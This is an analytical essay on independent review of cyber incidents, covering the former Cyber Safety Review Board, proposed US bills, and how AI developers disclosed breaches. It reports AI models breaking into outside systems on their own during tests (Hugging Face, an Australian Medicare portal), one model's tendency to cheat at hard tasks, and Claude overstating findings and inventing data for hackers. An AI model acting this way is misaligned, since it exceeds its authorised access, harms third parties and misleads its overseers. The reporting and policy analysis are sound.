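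In *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026), the cybersecurity lawyer Paul Rosenzweig called such explanations self-serving, though "perhaps accurate," and argued that an independent body should check them. Lauren Zabierek, a former CISA employee, told Hanson that investigators examine every plane crash thoroughly and publish what they learn, while software has "no standing equivalent."

The old Board might not have filled this gap. Its charter allowed it to review accidents, because the government defines a significant cyber incident by the harm it does, whether or not hackers caused it. But all three of the Board's completed reviews concerned hackers or a flaw that hackers could exploit. Someone in government would also have had to assign it the outages.

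### What outside questions added in the Microsoft case

The Board's most important contribution was to ask Microsoft what evidence supported the September post. No outsider could have discovered that Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the 2016 key, because only Microsoft knew what it had searched. The Board's questions probably also led Microsoft to correct the post sooner.

Outside researchers can learn a lot without such access, but not everything. Wiz could tell from public records that Microsoft still trusted an expired key, but only the Board found out why.

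The Board also heard from people Microsoft had no reason to quote, including American and British officials who had worked with incomplete or mistaken information from the company. A company's account of an intrusion into its systems can be accurate and still leave out how the company treated its customers.

The Midnight Blizzard intrusion is a useful comparison because Microsoft suffered it a few months after the state intrusion the Board reviewed, but no independent body reviewed this one. Microsoft disclosed it faster, but did not explain why a test application could reach executives' mail or say when the hackers got into source code. The Board might have learned both by asking Microsoft.

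Journalists and Congress can also question Microsoft from outside. ProPublica revealed the ignored warning about the SolarWinds flaw and the use of engineers in China to work on Defense Department systems, neither of which the Board had reported. But journalists depend on insiders who are willing to talk, and a company doesn't have to answer journalists' questions. Congress can compel answers, but lawmakers relied heavily on the Board's findings when they questioned Brad Smith in June 2024.

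### Should the government bring the old Board back?

Robert Silvers, the Board's former chair, told Hanson that independent reviews are more necessary because AI is making cyberattacks faster and more severe. He has an interest in the Board's reputation, but the Microsoft case supports his view that the reviews are valuable.

In early 2025 Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman from New York who now leads the House committee on homeland security, asked Noem for "a thorough review of the Board's structure" before she filled its seats again. He warned that there was "currently no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest."

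Garbarino's claim is wrong if taken literally, because the Board had disclosure and recusal rules and the department applied them in the Microsoft review. But outsiders could not check how well the rules worked, and even the number of recusals is disputed. His claim would be easier to defend if he meant that the department policed its own Board with no one overseeing the department.

Publishing each recusal and the reason for it would help address conflicts of interest, as would letting the company under review object to a member before work begins. These changes would take months at most, whereas the seats have been empty for nearly two years. The department also cited cost, not conflicts of interest, as its reason for the dismissals.

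Arguments like this are normal for a young institution. In written testimony to the Senate, Herr (2024) pointed out that the US government first created a body to investigate air accidents in the 1920s, but the National Transportation Safety Board took its present form only in the 1970s. In between, people fought over the investigating body's membership, size and independence. He thought the cyber board needed the same debates. The air-safety example supports reforming a board but is a poor argument for leaving it without members.

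### Markey's independent board

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced his bill on September 24, 2026, after AI models had hacked into outside systems on their own. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Markey argued that the public was learning about these attacks piecemeal and could not depend on "companies with little incentive to disclose their failures" for a full account.

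CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) describes a body quite different from the old Board. The president would appoint five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The body would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and could subpoena witnesses. It would coordinate with the secretary of commerce but work separately from regulators, and could not assign legal fault or liability.

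This would address part of Garbarino's objection. Senators could publicly question nominees about their ties to industry, and full-time members would not be working for one technology company while investigating another. Former employers and future jobs could still create conflicts of interest.

Requiring Senate confirmation can delay appointments, however. Rosenzweig noted in November 2026 that CISA had been without a leader since January 2025 and that the latest nominee faced enough opposition in the Senate to block confirmation. A board with five seats to fill could easily remain empty for just as long. Fixed terms protect members only if the president cannot remove them early.

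The bill's main weakness is its scope. According to CyberScoop, the board would review hacks led by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Markey's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, has a broader heading that refers to hacks "assisted by" AI. Storm-0558 would not qualify under either description, since nothing suggests that the group used AI to forge its tokens. **A board with this remit would have had stronger powers than the old one but no authority to use them on the Microsoft intrusion.**

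### The ROOT CAUSE Act

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 17, 2026, within days of Microsoft's email outage. In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) connected the bill with that month's series of outages. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. According to the bill's official title, the board would find root causes and recommend ways to prevent similar incidents.

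The words "Cyber and AI" in the title suggest a wider remit than Markey's, one that could include an ordinary state intrusion like Storm-0558. Silvers told Hanson that the bill would require reviews by law, a change from the old Board, which existed only under an executive order. The title does not indicate whether the board could issue subpoenas or who would serve on it.

Housing the board in CISA has some advantages. CISA's staff helped the State Department in June 2023 and later tried to recreate the intrusion, so they would not have to learn the subject from the company under review. CISA will also receive companies' confidential incident reports once the 2022 reporting law takes effect, and a board inside the agency might be able to use them more easily.

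But CISA is a weak agency to build on at the moment. Around 1,000 workers had left, according to Starks (2026) in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*. The agency also belongs to the department that dismissed the last Board, and an investigation board inside CISA would sometimes have to judge the agency's own work. In a thorough review of the Storm-0558 intrusion, for example, the board would ask whether CISA had pressed Microsoft hard enough for information.

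The Biden administration had also wanted to keep the Board inside the department. In April 2023, DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed requiring the secretary to establish it there, in consultation with the attorney general. Congress didn't pass the bill, so in January 2025 no law required the department to maintain the Board. Such a law would have made it harder for the department to dismiss the Board's members, though it could not have guaranteed good appointments or enough money.

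### Which powers would have mattered in the Microsoft review

The table applies the main features of Markey's bill to the Microsoft case, setting aside the limit to AI.

| Feature | Probable effect on the Microsoft review |
|---|---|
| Subpoenas for witnesses | Large. The Board could have questioned the people who stopped rotating the keys, even if Microsoft objected |
| Technical staff | Moderate. Engineers could have tested what Google, Amazon and Oracle said about their own defenses |
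| Review of near misses | Moderate. Attacks that failed would have shown which of Microsoft's safeguards worked |
| Confirmed members with five-year terms | Small for this review, but they might have kept the Salt Typhoon review going |
| No finding of legal fault | Small. The old Board could not decide who owed damages either |

Subpoenas would have helped the Board most with its finding about Microsoft's culture, which it inferred mainly from a series of mistakes. Sworn interviews might have shown whether managers considered the risk of old keys and accepted it, or never discussed it.

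However, the Board never reported that Microsoft had refused an interview. The threat of a subpoena might have mattered more than its use, especially when Microsoft declined to explain how it was considering a correction, but a subpoena normally cannot force a company to hand over confidential legal advice.

Even with a subpoena, investigators could not have established how Storm-0558 obtained the key, because Microsoft no longer had the relevant logs. Requiring providers to keep such logs would have done more to explain the theft.

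The public also waited about four months to learn what the Board already knew, that the crash-dump explanation lacked evidence. The September post stayed up uncorrected during that time. A successor should be able to publish an important correction during a review, after giving the company a few days to publish it first.

If a board that relies on cooperation could publish companies' answers immediately, companies would tell it less. A board with subpoena power would be less vulnerable to this because it could compel answers. This is a good reason for Congress to consider the two powers together.

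### What happens on January 3

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first. If they lapse, members would have to reintroduce them. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, reported that Democrats had won the House and the Senate in November and that the leaders of the homeland security committees were already preparing their agendas. Markey's party will therefore control the committees that would consider a new version of his bill. The ROOT CAUSE Act has a sponsor from each party.

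The new majority seems most interested in AI. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported on December 2 that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Hacks by AI models may motivate Congress to create a board, although the Microsoft report did not. Congress could also respond to those hacks with a law too narrow to cover the next theft of a cloud provider's signing key.

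Any bill would also need the signature of Trump, whose administration dismissed the old Board's members, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. The Department of Homeland Security could restore the Board without waiting for Congress by appointing new members under Biden's order, but they would again have no subpoena power and the department could dismiss them just as easily.

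## How AI developers' disclosures compare with the Board's recommendations

AI developers are now in much the same position as Microsoft was in 2023. When their systems play a part in a break-in, they often have the only full records, and everyone else depends on what they choose to disclose. The Board wrote its recommendations for cloud providers, but they are also a useful standard for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both companies have at times updated or corrected their public accounts much faster than Microsoft corrected its September post. But in 2026 OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn an Australian government agency that one of its models had broken into the agency's system.

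The Board's recommendations on disclosure come down to five questions:

1. Did the company tell the government?
2. Did it say what it did not yet know?
3. Did it correct its errors promptly?
4. Did it reach the victims in a way they would recognize?
5. Did it publish the flaws involved?

### The theft that OpenAI did not announce

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times first reported the breach on July 4, 2024, citing two people familiar with it. Executives had told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the company's directors, but they did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

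According to the newspaper, the executives did not disclose the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

The argument about customers is fair, since they could not have acted on a warning. The argument about national security is weaker. The Board asked companies to report intrusions when they suspect a state is responsible, and OpenAI apparently did not suspect one. But the FBI is better placed than a software company to judge who a hacker works for, and it could not check OpenAI's belief because it had not heard of the theft.

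Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent the directors a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him and said his security concerns were not the reason. It also disputed his description of the incident, but it has not published an account detailed enough for outsiders to judge who was right.

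### Hackers who used Claude

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it said, it banned the hackers' accounts, notified affected organizations where appropriate and coordinated with the authorities.

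The hackers had used Anthropic's product, Claude, rather than breaking into the company. The victims still depended on Anthropic much as Microsoft's customers had depended on Microsoft in 2023, because Anthropic's logs recorded what the hackers asked Claude to do.

Anthropic first reported in its blog post that the attack made thousands of requests per second, which greatly exaggerated how far it exceeded human speed. The next day, Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and added a note describing the correction. Microsoft took 188 days to correct its September post, though a wrong number is easier to fix than a failed theory about a stolen key.

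Security researchers' more serious complaint was that they could not check the report. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the internet addresses and file fingerprints that defenders search for in their own logs. Microsoft, by contrast, had published nearly 40 of Storm-0558's addresses within three days of its first statement. Anthropic also did not explain what tied the hackers to the Chinese state, and some critics suspected the report was marketing.

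Anthropic may have shared such evidence privately with victims and agencies, but an organization it had not contacted couldn't use the report to look for the same hackers. Anthropic did acknowledge in the report that Claude had often overstated its findings to the hackers and had sometimes made up data. A company interested only in advertising its model's abilities would probably have left that out.

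### One day to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 20, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models, which it had been testing, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

In that first post, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and promised a technical report. It added dated updates on July 28 and 29. In the first, it disclosed that its models had also entered four accounts on other services as part of the incident, and a few more during other tests. Because the updates appeared on the original post, readers could follow the changes more easily than in the Midnight Blizzard case.

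OpenAI had little chance of hiding the incident. The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gave the company some credit for its speed but pointed out that Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the authorities. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. They might soon have identified the company themselves.

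OpenAI's August account was longer and less flattering than its July one. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. In August it disclosed that staff had seen warning signs as early as late May. On June 27 responders had traced an alert to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI worded the admission differently in two documents it published on the same day in August. It wrote in the blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, and in the technical report that they "could have."

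OpenAI also let outsiders examine part of the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, published their own report on the models' behavior the same day. This is more than Microsoft offered for its September post. But as CyberScoop noted, AI companies control the scope, terms and time frames of such reviews. The security company CrowdStrike also checked OpenAI's findings, as one of the experts assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way because it can keep the experts' work out of court.

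OpenAI disclosed software flaws roughly as the Board recommended. It reported weaknesses in a JFrog product to JFrog, one of its software suppliers, and at least one of the weaknesses now has a number in the CVE catalog.

OpenAI's August blog post did not mention that a model had broken into an Australian government system. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in two weeks earlier.

### A warning in the tip-off inbox

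The system held statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance program, and belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs the program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on November 23 at a senator's request.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
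| June 19 | An OpenAI model gets into the statistics portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |
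| September 23 | OpenAI confirms the breach in public |

OpenAI emailed a public address for tips about security problems at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, although Australia's cyber agency has a hotline that anyone can call at any hour. The email described a vulnerability that "an OpenAI model" had identified, explained what the model had read, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. This was useful, but the message resembled a report from a helpful researcher, and the agency handled it like one. Staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox.

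The agency and the government also added delays. Nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to, so both the company and the government had an interest in the timing.

OpenAI also wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Eighteen days later, on September 28, it said that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, according to Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. OpenAI may have found new evidence in between, or may have meant different things by "credentials". Either way, a security team that relied on the email could have put off replacing passwords it needed to replace at once. Microsoft had similarly reported "no evidence" of access to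 source code in January 2024, a reassurance that did not last.

In other respects the September 28 statement was good. OpenAI listed three more Australian bodies whose systems its models had used, including one where attempts to get past access controls had failed. It acknowledged that it was unclear how much of the information at a Victorian health agency should have been accessible. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also apologized for its response as well as the breach.

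By then Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had promised legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). On October 6 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information." Kwon promised to notify affected parties immediately in future (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

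Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner." He also said that Anthropic had found no unauthorized access to Australian government sites, so it had no such incident to report there.

### Cathedral's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic soon explained an intrusion into its own systems. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on October 28, in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, that AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral had got in through business software made by another company. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for finding and reporting weaknesses.

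The most detailed account available comes from The Washington Post, which reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the agents reached meeting notes, salary and job-offer details, and internal chats about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which contained business contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its AI code or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

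Anthropic told federal officials about the intrusion. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that it had found no sign of anyone else using the same weaknesses. It kept the affected software off until the supplier confirmed a fix.

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about almost everything else. Cathedral presented its findings as a warning to American companies that ordinary business software could expose even the most advanced of them. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the program's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

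Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to describe events in their own favor. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic was three weeks from listing its shares. Alex Stamos, now head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the newspaper's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. His view supports Cathedral on the importance of the finding, but it doesn't establish what Cathedral did once it was inside. Anthropic's logs might establish that, but the public has not seen them.

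### Five cases against five questions

The table applies the Board's questions to what the companies and others have made public.

| Case | Government told | Unknowns stated | Errors corrected | Victims reached | Flaws published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | No | No announcement | No announcement | Employees, at a meeting | No |
| Claude used for spying, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes, in one day | Yes, according to Anthropic | Methods, but no indicators |
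| Hugging Face, 2026 | By Hugging Face; OpenAI's own part unclear | Yes | Fuller account after 36 days | Yes, the day OpenAI made the connection | Reported to the supplier; at least one in CVE |
| Services Australia, 2026 | Late | Partly | Statement on credentials changed after 18 days | Late, through a general inbox | Reported to the agency |
| Cathedral, 2026 | Yes | Partly | In dispute | Unclear | Reported to the supplier |

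OpenAI's best and worst results in 2026 came within two months of each other, so changes at the company over time can't explain the gap. The most obvious difference is that Hugging Face had already detected its intruder and gone public, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing. OpenAI disclosed quickly in the first case, when Hugging Face held half the evidence, and slowly in the second, when OpenAI held all of it.

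Part of the delay may have a more innocent explanation, because OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs and was sorting many cases at once. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes a rolling process that began with the cases where models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service. By that standard, though, the breach of a government health system should have been among the first cases handled.

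Anthropic's 2025 report is the main counterexample, because the company published it when few outsiders knew of the campaign. But the report mostly described someone else's misconduct, and Anthropic could present itself as having caught them. All five cases in the table also became public, so the table omits any breach that a company has successfully hidden.

### Where the comparison with Microsoft holds

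The State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion without Microsoft's help, but Services Australia did not notice OpenAI's model in 83 days. OpenAI's records showed which model had entered the portal, what it had been asked to do and which files it had read.

The agency was in a worse position than Microsoft's customers in one respect. It had not chosen to give OpenAI these statistics, so it had no service contract for the portal that required OpenAI to warn it, and it could not respond to a late warning by declining to renew. The same is true of most organizations that an AI agent might break into. The Board's argument that people need prompt and accurate information to judge their risk therefore applies at least as strongly to these organizations.

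It also applies to governments that depend on these companies to learn early how states use AI. Only Anthropic could have reported in detail what the hackers had asked Claude to do in 2025. If the company got the attribution wrong, hardly anyone else had the evidence to correct it.

### Where it weakens

The 2023 theft from OpenAI's forum took the company's own research secrets rather than customers' email, so ChatGPT users did not need to change their passwords. A public announcement might have alerted rival intelligence services that the forum was worth attacking again. That risk is a decent argument against publishing immediately, but not against reporting the theft to the FBI in confidence.

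The argument for early reporting is stronger if hackers steal model weights. Microsoft could make every copy of the 2016 key useless by revoking it, but developers cannot revoke a copied model, so the government may be the only party able to do anything about the theft. OpenAI and Anthropic have not reported losing weights in any of the cases discussed here.

The comparison also works less well when the intruder is the company's own model, which the Board's recommendation on reporting state intrusions does not cover. The CVE catalog can list the software flaws that the model used, but it has no obvious place for a model's tendency to cheat at difficult tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later concluded that misaligned behavior had driven it. The root cause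 was partly how the company had trained its models, which a patch can't fix.

Yet a developer has less excuse for delaying disclosure when the intruder is its own model. Microsoft had only incomplete logs of what Storm-0558 had done, whereas OpenAI could read its models' actions and much of their written reasoning. OpenAI also did not have to identify a foreign hacker or avoid alerting one. However, it had a different incentive to wait, because telling a victim about such a breach means admitting responsibility for it.

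Some details would help attackers. A mail flaw that Microsoft has fixed on its own servers is of little use to anyone, but a method of getting one AI model to help with hacking might work on another company's model. Developers can reasonably keep such methods out of public reports. Disclosing when a company discovered a breach, when it warned the victim, and which of its earlier statements were wrong would not help attackers.

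### OpenAI's new deadlines

On September 16, a week before the Australian breach became public, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents of misbehavior by its models, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company also set deadlines for future disclosures, with six business days for straightforward cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Any employee can flag a case, and employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders.

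Complex cases involving other organizations go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no deadline. The Services Australia breach, OpenAI's most embarrassing case, would presumably have gone on that track, so the new deadlines would not have guaranteed a faster public account of it.

OpenAI cites security, legal duties and responsible disclosure as reasons for allowing more time. Responsible disclosure means giving an organization time to repair a flaw before publicizing it, and it is a good reason to delay telling the public. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal only on September 15, and an earlier announcement could have led others to try exploiting it. But responsible disclosure begins with telling the affected organization, so it doesn't justify the four weeks in which OpenAI had not told Services Australia.

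OpenAI could set a separate and much shorter deadline for notifying victims. Kwon's promise of immediate notice comes close. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. Both promises therefore depend on OpenAI continuing to choose to keep them.

### Anthropic as a listed company

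Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, making it subject to the securities rules that already applied to Microsoft. It must now report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K and describe in its annual reports how it manages cyber risks. OpenAI, which is still privately held, has no such duty.

The change matters less for the kinds of incident in the table than one might expect. The SEC's definition covers unauthorized events that endanger a company's own information systems or the information in them:

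- **An intrusion like Cathedral's** would fall within the definition, even though it came through a supplier's software, because the rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns. But it would probably not be material to a company that the market valued at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.
- **Spying with the help of Claude** endangers the targets' systems rather than Anthropic's, so Item 1.05 would not clearly apply.
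- **A break-in by Anthropic's own model** at another organization has the same gap. This is a practical concern, since CyberScoop lists Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI among the companies whose models have hacked outsiders.
- **A theft of model weights** would almost certainly require a filing, because the company's value depends on them.

The listing may have a larger effect on Anthropic's blog posts. Shareholders can sue if they lose money after a misleading statement about security, so the company has a reason to check its claims and correct errors quickly, and its lawyers have a reason to remove anything uncertain. Anthropic may now be tempted to publish fewer early findings of the kind it corrected in November 2025.

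### Would existing law be enough?

At a House hearing on December 2, 2026, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said he wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate before considering new ones. According to CyberScoop, he also doubted the value of spending two or three years writing a rule, because the technology will have changed by the time the rule takes effect.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, made the more substantial case. He traced the Hugging Face incident to decisions by the people who designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. Courts can ask whether those people took reasonable care without first deciding what an AI model intended. Chilson also thought the Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive practices, much as Senator Wyden had asked it to do over Microsoft.

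This approach would deal with some of the harm careless developers cause, but it is less suited to disclosure. The main federal law against hacking requires intent, and in many of the reported cases no human had asked the model to break in. The law on deceptive practices is easier to apply to false statements than to silence, and OpenAI said nothing about its forum for more than a year. State laws on data breaches generally protect personal information, which OpenAI says its model did not take from Services Australia.

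California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, comes closer to the Board's recommendations by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But it mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so the Australian breach would probably not have qualified. Even if it had, the report would have gone to officials in California.

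Liability alone could make notices worse, because a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to describe a break-in as a vulnerability its model identified. At the hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, asked Congress to require developers to report serious incidents to federal regulators. Kwon had already told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. But a report to a regulator would not reach the victim unless the law also required the developer to contact the victim. Australia's government, which is preparing AI safety legislation for 2027, could include that requirement.
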